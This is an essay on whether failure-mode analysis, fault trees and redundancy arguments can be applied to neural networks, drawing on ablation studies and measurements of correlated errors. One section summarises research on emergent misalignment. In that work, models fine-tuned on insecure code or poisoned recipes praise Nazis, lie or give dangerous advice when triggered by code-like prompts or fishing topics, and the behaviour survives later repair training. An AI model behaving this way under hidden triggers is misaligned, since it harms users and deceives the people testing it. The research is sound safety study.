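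Some failures raised the scores. A black vertical line down the middle of the image increased Disp R-CNN's score for locating cars in three dimensions from 58% to 63%. Ceccarelli and Secci attribute most such gains to small fluctuations but treat this one as a partial exception. This result is weak evidence against coherence, but an analyst doing an ordinary FMEA would not expect a line of dead pixels to improve performance.

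They then injected 17 of the failures into a simulated car that steered by a single camera. They ran 150 drives for each failure and 150 with a clean image, for a total of 2,700 drives, or about 80 hours of simulated driving. The car crashed 4 times when the image was clean, 5 times when it had one dead pixel and 6 times when it had faint bands across it. Heavy blur, noise, condensation and a broken lens were among the worst failures, although most of the detectors had performed well with broken lenses. Some drives succeeded even with a completely black image, because the car kept going ahead on a straight road and encountered nothing.

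These measurements can go into the effects column of an FMEA, but they apply to one driving network on one set of routes, and Ceccarelli and Secci accept that the results depend on the application. By contrast, a hardware engineer who tests one pump can expect other pumps of that model to behave in much the same way.

### Disabling parts of a language model

Ablation is the nearest thing to fault injection inside the network. Researchers run the network with one part's output replaced by zero, its average value, or its value from an unrelated input. If the parts worked like the pieces of a machine, disabling an important one would reduce the network's performance by at least what that part contributed, plus any damage to later parts that rely on it.

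In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they calculated how much it directly added to the model's score for its top-ranked next token, then disabled the layer and measured how far the score fell. For most layers and prompts, the score fell by less than the layer had directly added.

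When a layer was disabled, later layers partly compensated, which is known as the Hydra effect. In one example, disabling the attention part of layer 18 made the attention part of layer 20 contribute more. Some late MLPs normally lower the preferred token's score, and they lowered it less when support for that token weakened. In the middle of the network, these responses together made up for about 70% of the loss.

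Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same behaviour in several model families when they disabled single attention heads on ordinary text. For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's score and the score falls by only 0.2 without it, the rest of the model has restored 0.3. The amount restored varied widely between tokens. Sometimes the model restored more than the head had contributed, so its prediction improved. Perhaps 30% of the repair came from a simple rescaling step before the output, which amplifies the remaining signals when one disappears.

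The best-studied case involves a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to somebody. The next word should be "Mary", and in the small language model GPT-2, three attention heads contribute heavily to predicting it. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that the model's score for "Mary" is normally 2.57 above its score for "John", and that disabling all three heads changes this gap by only 0.28 because eight other heads compensate. Disabling all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of disabling each one alone.

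An FMEA analyst can identify a back-up pump from the drawings, and the Department of Defense's standard has a rule for such items. Nobody designed the back-up heads in GPT-2, and they are hard to spot. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant back-up can look identical to an irrelevant part in the usual measurements of the intact model, including the effect of disabling it alone.

One method disables the known heads first, then looks for other heads whose removal does more damage than before. When it compares a documented back-up head with another head chosen at random, it ranks the back-up higher about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. But researchers have to know which heads to disable first, and the 144 heads in this version of GPT-2 can form 487,344 different sets of three.

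### Back-ups that were on all along

A newer explanation makes self-repair look less like a back-up switching on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four language models judge whether a statement is true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers varied the signal from these neurons, from its normal strength ($\lambda = 1$) through no information ($\lambda = 0$) to the value for the opposite verdict ($\lambda = -1$). They then measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the verdict. For 68 of them, the contribution followed a roughly straight line with a clear slope:

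$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma \lambda.$$

Suppose a unit has an own contribution of 0.5 and a slope $\gamma$ of −1.5. When the signal is at full strength, the unit contributes −1, which counts against the right verdict. When the signal disappears, it contributes 0.5. An experimenter who compares only these two cases sees the unit start to compensate for the missing signal, although its contribution follows the same rule in both. Of the 68 units, 52 had negative slopes and so counteracted the signal in this way.

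The same scale shows why the form of ablation matters. Suppose a neuron's value is 6 for a true statement and 2 for the matching false one. Replacing the 6 with the midpoint, 4, removes the signal about which statement the model is reading, and replacing it with 2 reverses that signal. But setting the neuron to zero, a common way to "remove" it, corresponds to $\lambda = -2$, which is a stronger indication of falsehood than the false statement produces.

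### When the model does better without a part

Rushing and Nanda saw improvements on single tokens, but some improvements hold across a whole task. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, looked for sets of up to three attention heads that a model would do better without. They tested three small language models on arithmetic, programming and two language tasks, choosing the heads on one set of examples and measuring accuracy on another. Without the chosen heads, accuracy rose in all twelve combinations of model and task, by 1.3 to 13.1 percentage points. The largest gain was in arithmetic, where one model's accuracy went from 70.4% to 83.5%.

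They also offer a possible explanation, using a simple model with two tasks and an input signal $U$, which is either 1 or −1. The correct output doesn't depend on $U$ in task A but includes the term $aU$ in task B. I set $a = 2$ for simplicity.

 The network has to use one multiplier, $t$, for both tasks. Its squared error from this signal is then $t^2$ on task A and $(2 - t)^2$ on task B:

| | Error on task A | Error on task B | Total |
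|---|---|---|---|
| Best compromise, $t = 1$ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Signal removed, $t = 0$ | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Nguyen and colleagues prove that training can concentrate the disputed signal in one head. Removing that head makes the network perfect at task A and worse at task B, even though training had found the best overall compromise. They don't claim that this happens in real language models.

In a fault tree for "wrong answer to a sum", the attention heads that hurt arithmetic would be like the isolation valve in the gas pipe, since the failure is more likely when they work. An analyst could add "head works" to the tree as an event. But the pipe had only one such part, which was shown on the drawing, while a language model might have a different set for every task.

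### Why an ablation result is not an effect entry

An effect entry in an FMEA worksheet describes what follows when a part fails in a stated way while everything else works normally. A finding that disabling certain heads changes a score by 0.28 doesn't provide this. The 0.28 is an average over many prompts, and the effect on a particular prompt may be much larger or in the opposite direction. It also depends on what the researchers substituted for the heads' output. Because other heads take over the job of the disabled ones, the figure doesn't show how much the model relies on that job.

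Attention heads in a deployed model don't normally stop working. When a detector misses a pedestrian at dusk, every weight has the value that training gave it, and the chip has done every calculation correctly. A complete table of ablations would therefore describe failures that hardly ever happen and omit those that do happen, such as the missed pedestrian.

Tracing a failure backwards runs into the same problem. A fault tree for the cooling system ends in events such as "pump A does not start". An analyst who starts from the missed pedestrian can follow the arithmetic back through every layer, but will find that each neuron correctly computed its output from its weights and inputs, so there is no failed part at the bottom of the tree. The analyst can only write "the weights are wrong for this image", which treats the whole network as a single component.

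Ablation is still useful for finding which parts of a network influence an answer. It can suggest where to look for the cause of an error, as long as nobody treats the size of the effect as a property of the part.

### Does a local repair leave the other rows valid?

After fitting a better valve, an engineer revises the FMEA worksheet rows for the valve and anything it touches, and keeps the rest. The usual repair for a neural network is fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of the failure. Fine-tuning can change any of the network's parameters, so the other rows stay valid only if the behaviour they describe does not change.

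In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on programming examples in which the assistant supplied insecure code without being asked to and without warning the user. As Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*, the resulting models also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. An analyst who knew about the training data might have added a row for insecure code to the FMEA table, but would have had no reason to revise the rows for medical advice.

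The 2026 study tested whether common remedies work. One remedy is to dilute the bad examples with ordinary helpful conversations. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on different mixtures, then asked eight open-ended questions 100 times each. They also asked the questions with an instruction to fill in a template and give the answer as a Python string, which resembles the format of the insecure code. The misaligned share of answers was:

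| Model | Insecure code in the mixture | Plain questions | With the Python instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The trigger can be an ordinary topic such as fishing. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user who was bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

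The researchers also tried a remedy closer to an ordinary repair. They took models trained on insecure code alone and fine-tuned them on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. Even after all 10,000, models could pass the standard questions and still misbehave when the prompt contained hints of code, so a team that tested only the standard questions would have concluded that the problem was fixed.

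The experiments show that an analyst can't assume the other rows are still valid after retraining just because the training examples had nothing to do with them. For the simulated car, checking those rows would mean repeating the 2,700 drives after each round of training. The experiments don't show how often an ordinary repair spoils something else, because the researchers chose harmful training data on purpose and a normal repair uses good data.

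### Can the side effects be predicted?

Some researchers think emergent misalignment is less surprising than it looks. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recorded each model's activations before fine-tuning, for both the harmful training examples and 822 test prompts. The closer a test prompt's activations were to the average for the training examples, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and training data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that a model's activations before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterwards.

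An analyst could use such distances to decide which rows to recheck first, but they would be less reliable for declaring a row safe. Li and colleagues averaged the scores of prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer with the strongest correlation, so single prompts are probably harder to predict. They also found that adding a few random tokens to the end of a question could considerably change how harmful the answer was, and that distance did not reliably predict these changes. A measure they fitted to the fine-tuned model's own answers did better, but it requires running that model first.

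### When tracing and editing work

Researchers can trace and change some things inside a network. Nguyen and colleagues cite work by Bair and others in 2026 that found small sets of attention heads for particular tasks. Removing a set badly damaged performance on its task and largely spared unrelated ones. Ahmad and colleagues' straight lines also predicted how later units would respond to untested signal strengths, with a typical error of 9% of each unit's range. They could roughly rank the units by how strongly they would respond from the weights alone, which is close to deriving an effect from a design. But the ranking didn't show whether a unit would oppose the signal or reinforce it, which is information an FMEA would need.

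Finding where a behaviour comes from doesn't always help to change it. In causal tracing, researchers scramble part of a prompt, then restore the original values in one part of the network at a time to see which part brings back the right answer. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Hase and others, which found that the layers causal tracing identifies weren't the best place to edit a fact.

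Li and colleagues tried to repair a model that had become misaligned after training on bad medical advice. They identified a direction in its internal values that separated misaligned answers from aligned ones. Removing it reduced the share of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%. They then took the unrepaired medical model and removed a direction identified in a sister model, which had started from the same network but trained on insecure code. The share rose from 4.48% to 15.28%.

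## Independence: do learned models fail separately?

Engineers who can't trace or repair a network's misses can still run a second network beside it and have the car brake if either one reports a pedestrian. Each network is then a channel, one of several redundant paths that perform the same function. Unlike two copies of one network, two separately trained networks may miss different pedestrians. But it doesn't help much to hear that they are "independent", because people use that word for at least three different claims:

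- **Separate construction.** Two teams built the networks without sharing code, training images or advice.
- **Independence given the input.** For one particular image, knowing that the first team's network failed on it doesn't change the chance that the second team's network does.
- **Independence over all inputs.** For an image drawn at random from the operating distribution, the probability that both networks fail equals the product of their separate failure probabilities.

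The product rule for an AND gate needs independence over all inputs. Separate construction is usually the only one of the three that a team can show from its records, and it is a fair argument only for independence given the input. If two students who have never met sit the same exam and one gets question 7 wrong, the question is probably hard, so the other student is more likely to have got it wrong too.

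### The arithmetic of hard inputs

Software engineers ran into this problem decades ago. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system runs them all and takes a majority vote. Engineers hoped the programs would fail as independently as well-made hardware. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out what building programs separately implies about their failures.

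Let $q(x)$ be the probability that a randomly built version fails on input $x$. For a neural network, $q(x)$ is the share of possible training runs that would produce a network that fails on $x$. The probability that a random version fails on a random input is the average of $q$ over the operating distribution, $\bar q = E[q(X)]$.

Now take two versions built separately. On a given input $x$, both fail with probability $q(x)^2$, which is independence given the input. Averaging over all inputs gives

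$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[q(X)^2] = \bar q^{\,2} + \mathrm{Var}(q(X)),$$

where the last step is just the definition of variance. The product rule gives only $\bar q^{\,2}$. The two agree if the variance is zero, and that happens only if every input is equally hard, apart from inputs that never come up.

Suppose 10% of images are hard, with $q = 0.4$, and no version fails on the rest. The average failure probability is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, so the product rule predicts that both versions fail on 0.04² = 0.0016 of images. But both fail on 0.4² = 0.16 of the hard images and none of the others, which is 0.016 of all images, ten times the prediction. The difference, 0.0144, is the variance of $q$. Equivalently, if version A has failed, the image must be hard, so version B fails with probability 0.4 instead of 0.04.

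Making the versions more reliable doesn't restore independence. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical distribution in which about 99% of inputs cause no version to fail, no input causes more than a tenth of the versions to fail, and the average failure probability is 2 in 10,000. Two versions would then both fail on about 6 inputs in a million, while the product rule gives about 4 in 100 million. A majority vote of five versions would be roughly a hundred times more reliable than one version, compared with more than 100,000 times if failures were independent. Getting below one failure in a billion would take seventeen versions, rather than the five needed under independence.

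Voting can also make things worse. If every version that fails counts against the right answer, the vote on a single input fails with these probabilities:

| Share of versions that fail on the input | One version | Vote of 3 | Vote of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.003% |
| 40% | 40% | 35% | 21% |
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 79% |

When most versions get an input wrong, adding voters makes a wrong answer more likely. Eckhardt and Lee proved that a majority vote beats a single randomly chosen version, on average, as long as no input causes more than half of the versions to fail. Otherwise, the result depends on the mix of inputs. In one of their examples, the vote gets more accurate as versions are added, up to seven, and then gets less accurate.

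All of this describes the average over pairs that separate teams might produce, and any one pair can be better or worse than that average. Two particular networks might never fail on the same image. For this reason, Popov and Strigini (1998) considered specific pairs in *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems*. An engineer with two trained networks has a specific pair, so the formula gives a reason to expect dependent failures, but the engineer has to measure how dependent they are.

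### Deliberately different methods

In Eckhardt and Lee's model both versions come from the same population, so they find the same inputs hard. A designer could instead choose two methods that find different inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to this case. If $q_A(x)$ and $q_B(x)$ are the failure probabilities under the two methods, the same averaging gives

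$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[q_A(X)\,q_B(X)] = \bar q_A\,\bar q_B + \mathrm{Cov}(q_A, q_B).$$

A variance can't be negative, but a covariance can, so two different methods could in theory do better than independence. Suppose each method has its own 10% of hard images, on which it fails with probability 0.4:

| Overlap between the two sets of hard images | Both fail |
|---|---|
| The same images | 0.016 |
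| Unrelated, so 1% of images are hard for both | 0.0016 |
| No image is hard for both | 0 |

Each method alone still fails on 4% of images in every row. The product rule happens to be right in the middle one.

Designers can look for inputs that are hard for both channels. A neural network that processes camera images may miss people in dark coats at dusk, and a laser scanner can miss dark coats too. A radar is more likely to have different hard cases because it doesn't depend on visible light or the colour of a coat.

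Small differences between versions probably aren't enough to make them fail separately. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to reduce the faults that make programs fail together. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike in what they still get wrong. If two self-driving teams keep retraining their models on the same published set of difficult scenes, the models might become more alike in the same way.

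### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

A year after Eckhardt and Lee's paper, Knight and Leveson reported the classic experiment in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and told them not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program that had already passed several million tests.

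Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. This actually happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once. The difference is about a hundred standard deviations, too large to be due to chance.

Some pairs were much further from independence than the total suggests. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California 936 times. The product rule predicts about two joint failures, but there were 325. The Virginia program's overall failure rate was 0.2%, but it failed about a third of the time when the California program did.

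The faults behind these failures show how programmers working separately can make the same mistake. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the second possibility. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, because the rest of the code was different, but the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but goes wrong in borderline cases when the computer rounds the numbers.

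Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had tested only one application, with programs of at most about a thousand lines. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than it would be if versions failed independently, not that it is useless. They suggested using more versions and calculating with Eckhardt and Lee's model.

N-version programming was too expensive for most projects to try. Language models have lowered the cost, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have started to generate many versions of a program from one specification. But if a single language model writes all the versions, they may not even count as separately built.

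### Image networks trained apart

For neural networks, researchers usually report the error correlation. Each model gets a 1 for an input it gets wrong and a 0 for one it gets right, and the error correlation $r$ is the Pearson correlation between the two lists. It is 0 if the errors are independent over all inputs and 1 if the models always fail together. For two channels that each fail with probability $p$, rearranging the definition gives

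$$P(\text{both fail}) = p^2 + r\,p\,(1-p) \approx r p + p^2,$$

where the approximation holds for small $p$. When $p$ is much smaller than $r$, the term $rp$ dominates, so $r$ does much the same job as the beta factor does for pumps. In the example with 10% hard images, $r$ is 0.375.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured $r$ for pairs of small image networks. One task was to recognise handwritten letters and the other to sort tiny colour photographs into ten classes, such as animals and vehicles. They varied whether the two networks shared their training images, their arrangement of layers and the method for setting their random starting values. Only the training images made much difference:

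| Training images | Error correlation, letters | Error correlation, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| The same for both networks | 0.71 | 0.73–0.74 |
| No image in common | 0.57–0.58 | 0.65–0.66 |

When the two networks trained on letters had no training images in common, each got about 10% of the letters wrong. The product rule therefore predicts that both would be wrong on about 1%. With $r$ at 0.58, both were wrong on about 6%, so the second network failed on roughly six in ten of the first one's errors.

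The networks were simple even by 2021 standards, and the separate training sets were two halves of one image collection. Two companies that collect their own images in different countries might get a lower correlation. But many real projects start from the same public image collections, and the experiment suggests that sharing data raises the correlation.

The two networks' errors were more strongly correlated when the networks were confident. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the test images into eight groups by how uncertain the two networks were. For pairs trained on separate images, the error correlation was about 1 in the most certain group and between 0.23 and 0.28 in the least certain. The most certain group probably contains few errors, and some of those may be images that people labelled wrongly. Still, a second channel is most needed to catch confident errors, because they give no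 warning.

They then tried to train the networks to fail independently by adding a penalty whenever one agreed with the other's wrong answer. A mild penalty lowered the correlation to about 0.5 and raised the accuracy of the pair's combined answers by almost one percentage point, from 93.5%. A severe penalty pushed the correlation below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%, and it is easy to make two networks fail on different inputs by making them fail more often.

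Adding more networks helped less than one would hope. Five separately trained networks, each wrong on about 9% of letters, were all wrong together on 4% of letters, while the product rule predicts about 6 letters in a million.

In a last experiment, five networks each classified three-dimensional digits from a different angle, as a crude stand-in for five sensors. The average error correlation dropped to about 0.24. The individual networks were much less accurate, with error rates between 18% and 30%, but at least one of the five was right on 97% of digits. If their failures had been independent, the product rule would have given 99.9%. Gottschalk and colleagues warn that the result doesn't carry over directly to cameras, laser scanners and radars, which differ from one another far more than five views of a digit do.

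### The cost of proving independence

Redundancy attracts developers of driverless cars partly because it could reduce the amount of testing they need. Suppose the perception system may miss at most 1 pedestrian in a million. By the $3/p$ rule for sampling, showing this directly takes about 3 million independent test cases without a miss. If the system has two channels that fail independently, each may miss up to 1 pedestrian in 1,000, which takes fewer than 4,000 cases per channel to show.

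The saving is real only if the error correlation is tiny. With $p$ at 0.001, even a correlation of 0.001 adds $rp$ = 1 in a million to the joint failure probability and doubles it. So the team has to show that $r$ is below about 0.001, and that takes data as well. Gottschalk and colleagues considered the best case, in which the true correlation is exactly zero. An estimate of $r$ from $n$ test cases has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a team that wants 95% confidence needs

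$$\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n}} \leq 0.001, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n \geq \frac{1.96^2}{0.001^2} \approx 3.8 \text{ million}.$$

In general, the number is a small constant divided by the failure probability that the whole system has to meet, just as in the direct test. The two match because a joint failure of both channels is a system failure, so measuring how often the channels fail together requires counting the same events that the team hoped to avoid counting.

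For real driving the numbers are far larger. Starting from German road deaths in 2019 and their most favourable assumptions, several of which are admitted guesses, Gottschalk and colleagues estimated how many labelled camera frames it would take to show that perception is safe enough:

| System under test | Labelled frames |
|---|---|
| One system, tested directly | 1.5 trillion |
| Two channels with independent errors | 52 million |
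| Two channels with an error correlation of 0.01 | 37 billion |

The middle row looks feasible for a large company. But none of their ordinary pairs of networks came anywhere near 0.01, let alone zero.

Conventional software has the same problem. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify independence at the very low failure rates life-critical systems need, and that the informal arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it. A team could still argue from physics that a radar and a camera have little in common. That argument may well be right, but it would be an engineering judgement about $r$, like the assumed beta factors for NASA's seals.

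### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Researchers have compared errors across far more language models than image networks, mostly with multiple-choice questions. These questions let researchers check whether two models that are both wrong give the same wrong answer, which error correlation doesn't measure. This matters for any system that compares two models' answers and stops when they differ, because such a system fails silently only if the wrong answers match.

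*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the published answers of 71 models to about 14,000 questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, while random guessing among the wrong options would give 33%. For another 349 models and a harder set of questions, most with ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing.

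Models from the same company agreed on their errors more often. More surprisingly, so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This may be partly because strong models get the easy questions right, so the questions they miss are those with a tempting wrong option. A team that picks the two most accurate models on the market will therefore tend to get a pair whose errors match.

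Provider names are therefore a poor guide to diversity. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better guide in the text that models write. They had 38 models answer 100 open-ended prompts many times and measured how much one model's text helped a compression program shorten another's. Text from models that write in similar patterns compresses well together. They then gave the models ten unrelated sets of test questions and calculated how often each pair shared a wrong answer, on a scale where 0 is the rate expected by chance and 1 is the maximum.

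This shared failure averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar text and 0.086 for the pairs with the least similar. The difference in meaning between the models' answers, a more familiar measure, predicted almost nothing by itself, with shared failure averaging 0.141 at one end and 0.139 at the other. An engineer could therefore get a usable signal from how models write, without examining their internals. But even the most different pairs shared wrong answers more often than chance.

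Some reported correlations overstate how strongly models' failures are related. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 yes-or-no events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A forecaster who always says 50% and another who always says 40% would therefore have perfectly correlated errors, because both errors vary only with the outcome. The three models may well share biases, as all three overestimated the chance of "yes". But the 0.77 is partly a product of the definition and isn't comparable with the error correlations above.

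### Thirty answers from one model

A language model normally draws its words at random, so a developer can ask it the same question thirty times and combine the answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tests how much this helps. It separates independence given the input from independence over all inputs more cleanly than any of the studies above.

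They used Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that nobody can look up, and measured errors in powers of ten. Fifteen freely downloadable models gave about 2.5 million answers to 529 questions. The researchers split the error of answer $k$ to question $j$ into three parts:

$$e_{jk} = \mu + c_j + u_{jk}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the model's average error over all questions, $c_j$ is the additional error shared by all its answers to question $j$, and $u_{jk}$ is the remaining error specific to answer $k$. Averaging many answers to the same question shrinks only the $u_{jk}$ part.

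Given the question, the answers were independent for practical purposes. Apart from the shared part of the error, $c_j$, the errors of two answers from the same team had a correlation between −0.01 and 0.03. But in the typical model, $c_j$ made up 90.6% of the variation in error across answers to all the questions. Averaging does not remove this shared error. If the true answer is a thousand and a model's answers cluster around a hundred thousand, thirty of them will average about a hundred thousand.

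A standard formula converts this share, $\rho$, into the number of truly independent answers that a team of $N$ is worth:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho} = \frac{30}{1 + 29 \times 0.906} \approx 1.1.$$

Teams of thirty typically reduced the error of a single answer by only 1.7%. If the answers to each question had scattered around the truth, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. A higher sampling temperature, which makes a model's answers more varied, changed the teams' error by about 1% at most, because the error it added was almost all of the kind that averaging removes.

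Different models' answers to the same questions were also correlated, at 0.59, so thirty such answers would be equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. Teams that mixed five models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams that each used only one model. But none of 4,928 mixtures tested did significantly better than a team made up only of the most accurate model. Across the five-model mixtures, a team's error depended almost entirely on how accurate its members were and hardly at all on how different their errors were.

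These were small and mid-sized models that answered without extended reasoning, so the 90.6% may not hold for the strongest current systems. It also needn't hold for every task, since the shared part was smaller on fifteen questions about the number of objects in a container. On those questions, a team of thirty reduced the error by 21.7% for one model.

### When the vote loses to one of the voters

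*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models from different companies, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all fifteen got 84.3% of the questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

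Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting doesn't help is a little too harsh. The vote beat eleven of the fifteen models, and their average accuracy was only about 75%. The vote is a good choice for someone who doesn't know which model is best, and this is the case Eckhardt and Lee had in mind when they compared voting with a randomly chosen version. The vote is less accurate than the best model because it combines the four strong models with eleven weaker ones that often make the same mistakes.

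At least one model gave the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but picking out that answer required the answer key. A lawyer with fifteen conflicting opinions and no key can't tell which to believe.

The other 1.6% are the five questions that every model got wrong. If the errors had been independent, the chance of this happening on any given question would have been less than 1 in a billion. The models failed because one question referred to a document they didn't have, one was ambiguous, one concerned a point on which legal scholars disagree, and two had "both" or "none" as the right option. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, $q(x)$ was close to 1 for these questions, so a sixteenth model would probably have failed too. A pedestrian hidden from all of a car's cameras by a parked van is the same kind of input, however many networks process the images.

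### What a second channel buys

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) reviewed the evidence for conventional software in *Modelling software design diversity*. They concluded that using diverse versions clearly improves reliability over a single version, but that people disagree about the size of the gain, which is hard to determine for a particular system. The measurements on learned models fit that conclusion quite well.

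For two channels that each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000, the formula with $r$ gives the size of the gain:

| Error correlation | Both channels miss | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 times |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 | 91 times |
| 0.25 | 1 in 4,000 | 4 times |
| 0.6 | 1 in 1,700 | 1.7 times |

The correlations in the last two rows are close to those Gottschalk and colleagues measured for different views and for separate training images. Their networks had much higher error rates, so the correlations are a rough guide at best for a channel this reliable. Even in the last row, a second network reduces missed pedestrians by 40%, which makes it well worth adding but doesn't support an entry of 1 in a million in the fault tree.

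The gain also comes with more false alarms. A car that brakes when either network detects a pedestrian will brake for every false detection by either one. If it brakes only when both detect one, it has fewer false alarms but misses every pedestrian that either network misses. A majority vote among three networks is a compromise between these two rules.

How much a team gains from combining models depends mostly on what it varies between them. In the image experiments, changing the random starting values or the arrangement of layers made little difference. Separate training data helped somewhat more, and different views of the object helped most. For language models, it helps to compare accuracy first, because adding a less accurate model can do more harm than its different errors do good.

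Two channels can also be useful without a vote. A hospital could put each question about a dose to two language models and send it to a pharmacist whenever the answers differ. This would catch every case in which exactly one model is wrong, and also those in which both are wrong in different ways. On the questions with three wrong options that Kim and colleagues studied, the models gave different wrong answers in about 40% of their joint errors. In the other 60% they gave the same wrong answer, which in the hospital would reach the patient without a pharmacist's review.

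## Probabilities: a worked fault tree for a neural obstacle detector

Engineers who add a second channel still have to assign a probability to the basic event "the network misses an obstacle". A network's errors are systematic, so this probability can't be a wear-out rate like a bearing's.

Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, use an error rate over the operating distribution instead. Let $f(x)$ be the right answer for input $x$, $N(x)$ the network's answer, and $O(x)$ the probability that $x$ is the next input in use. The error rate is then

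$$G = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}[N(x) \neq f(x)]\; O(x),$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. This equals the probability of failure on demand, which the safety standard IEC 61508 uses for systems that act only when something calls on them, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant. A network's error rate can therefore go straight into a fault tree.

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, shows how much $O$ can matter. A network recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and two testers each try it on 1,000 images:

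| Images | Accuracy | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| First tester: 900 cats, 100 dogs | 94% | 6% |
| Second tester: 100 cats, 900 dogs | 86% | 14% |
| The mix in Germany: 4 cats to 3 dogs | 90.7% | 9.3% |

Both testers counted correctly, but neither figure is right for a customer in Germany. A pump's failure rate also depends on its surroundings, but an engineer can usually tell from physics which changes will matter. With a network, a change that looks trivial to a person may double the error rate. Zhao and colleagues assume the operating distribution stays constant and regard changes to it as a major challenge for any safety argument based on operating experience.

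The analyst multiplies the error rate by the number of demands per hour to get a rate per hour. A detector that misses 4% of obstacles misses one about every 12 days on a railway line with two obstacles a day, and about one every two years on a line with one obstacle a month.

### Splitting the situations instead of the network

An analyst who can't divide a network into parts can still divide up the situations it meets. If the classes of situation don't overlap and together cover everything, the law of total probability gives

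$$P(\text{miss}) = \sum_s P(s)\,P(\text{miss} \mid s).$$

Suppose a train's detector misses 2% of obstacles in daylight and 10% in the dark:

| Line | Obstacles in daylight | Obstacles in the dark | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly daytime traffic | 75% | 25% | 4% |
| Mostly night traffic | 10% | 90% | 9.2% |

An engineer can move the detector to the second line and recalculate its miss rate without new tests. The calculation doesn't require dividing the detector into internal parts or assuming that failures are independent, because it only adds up errors from separate situations.

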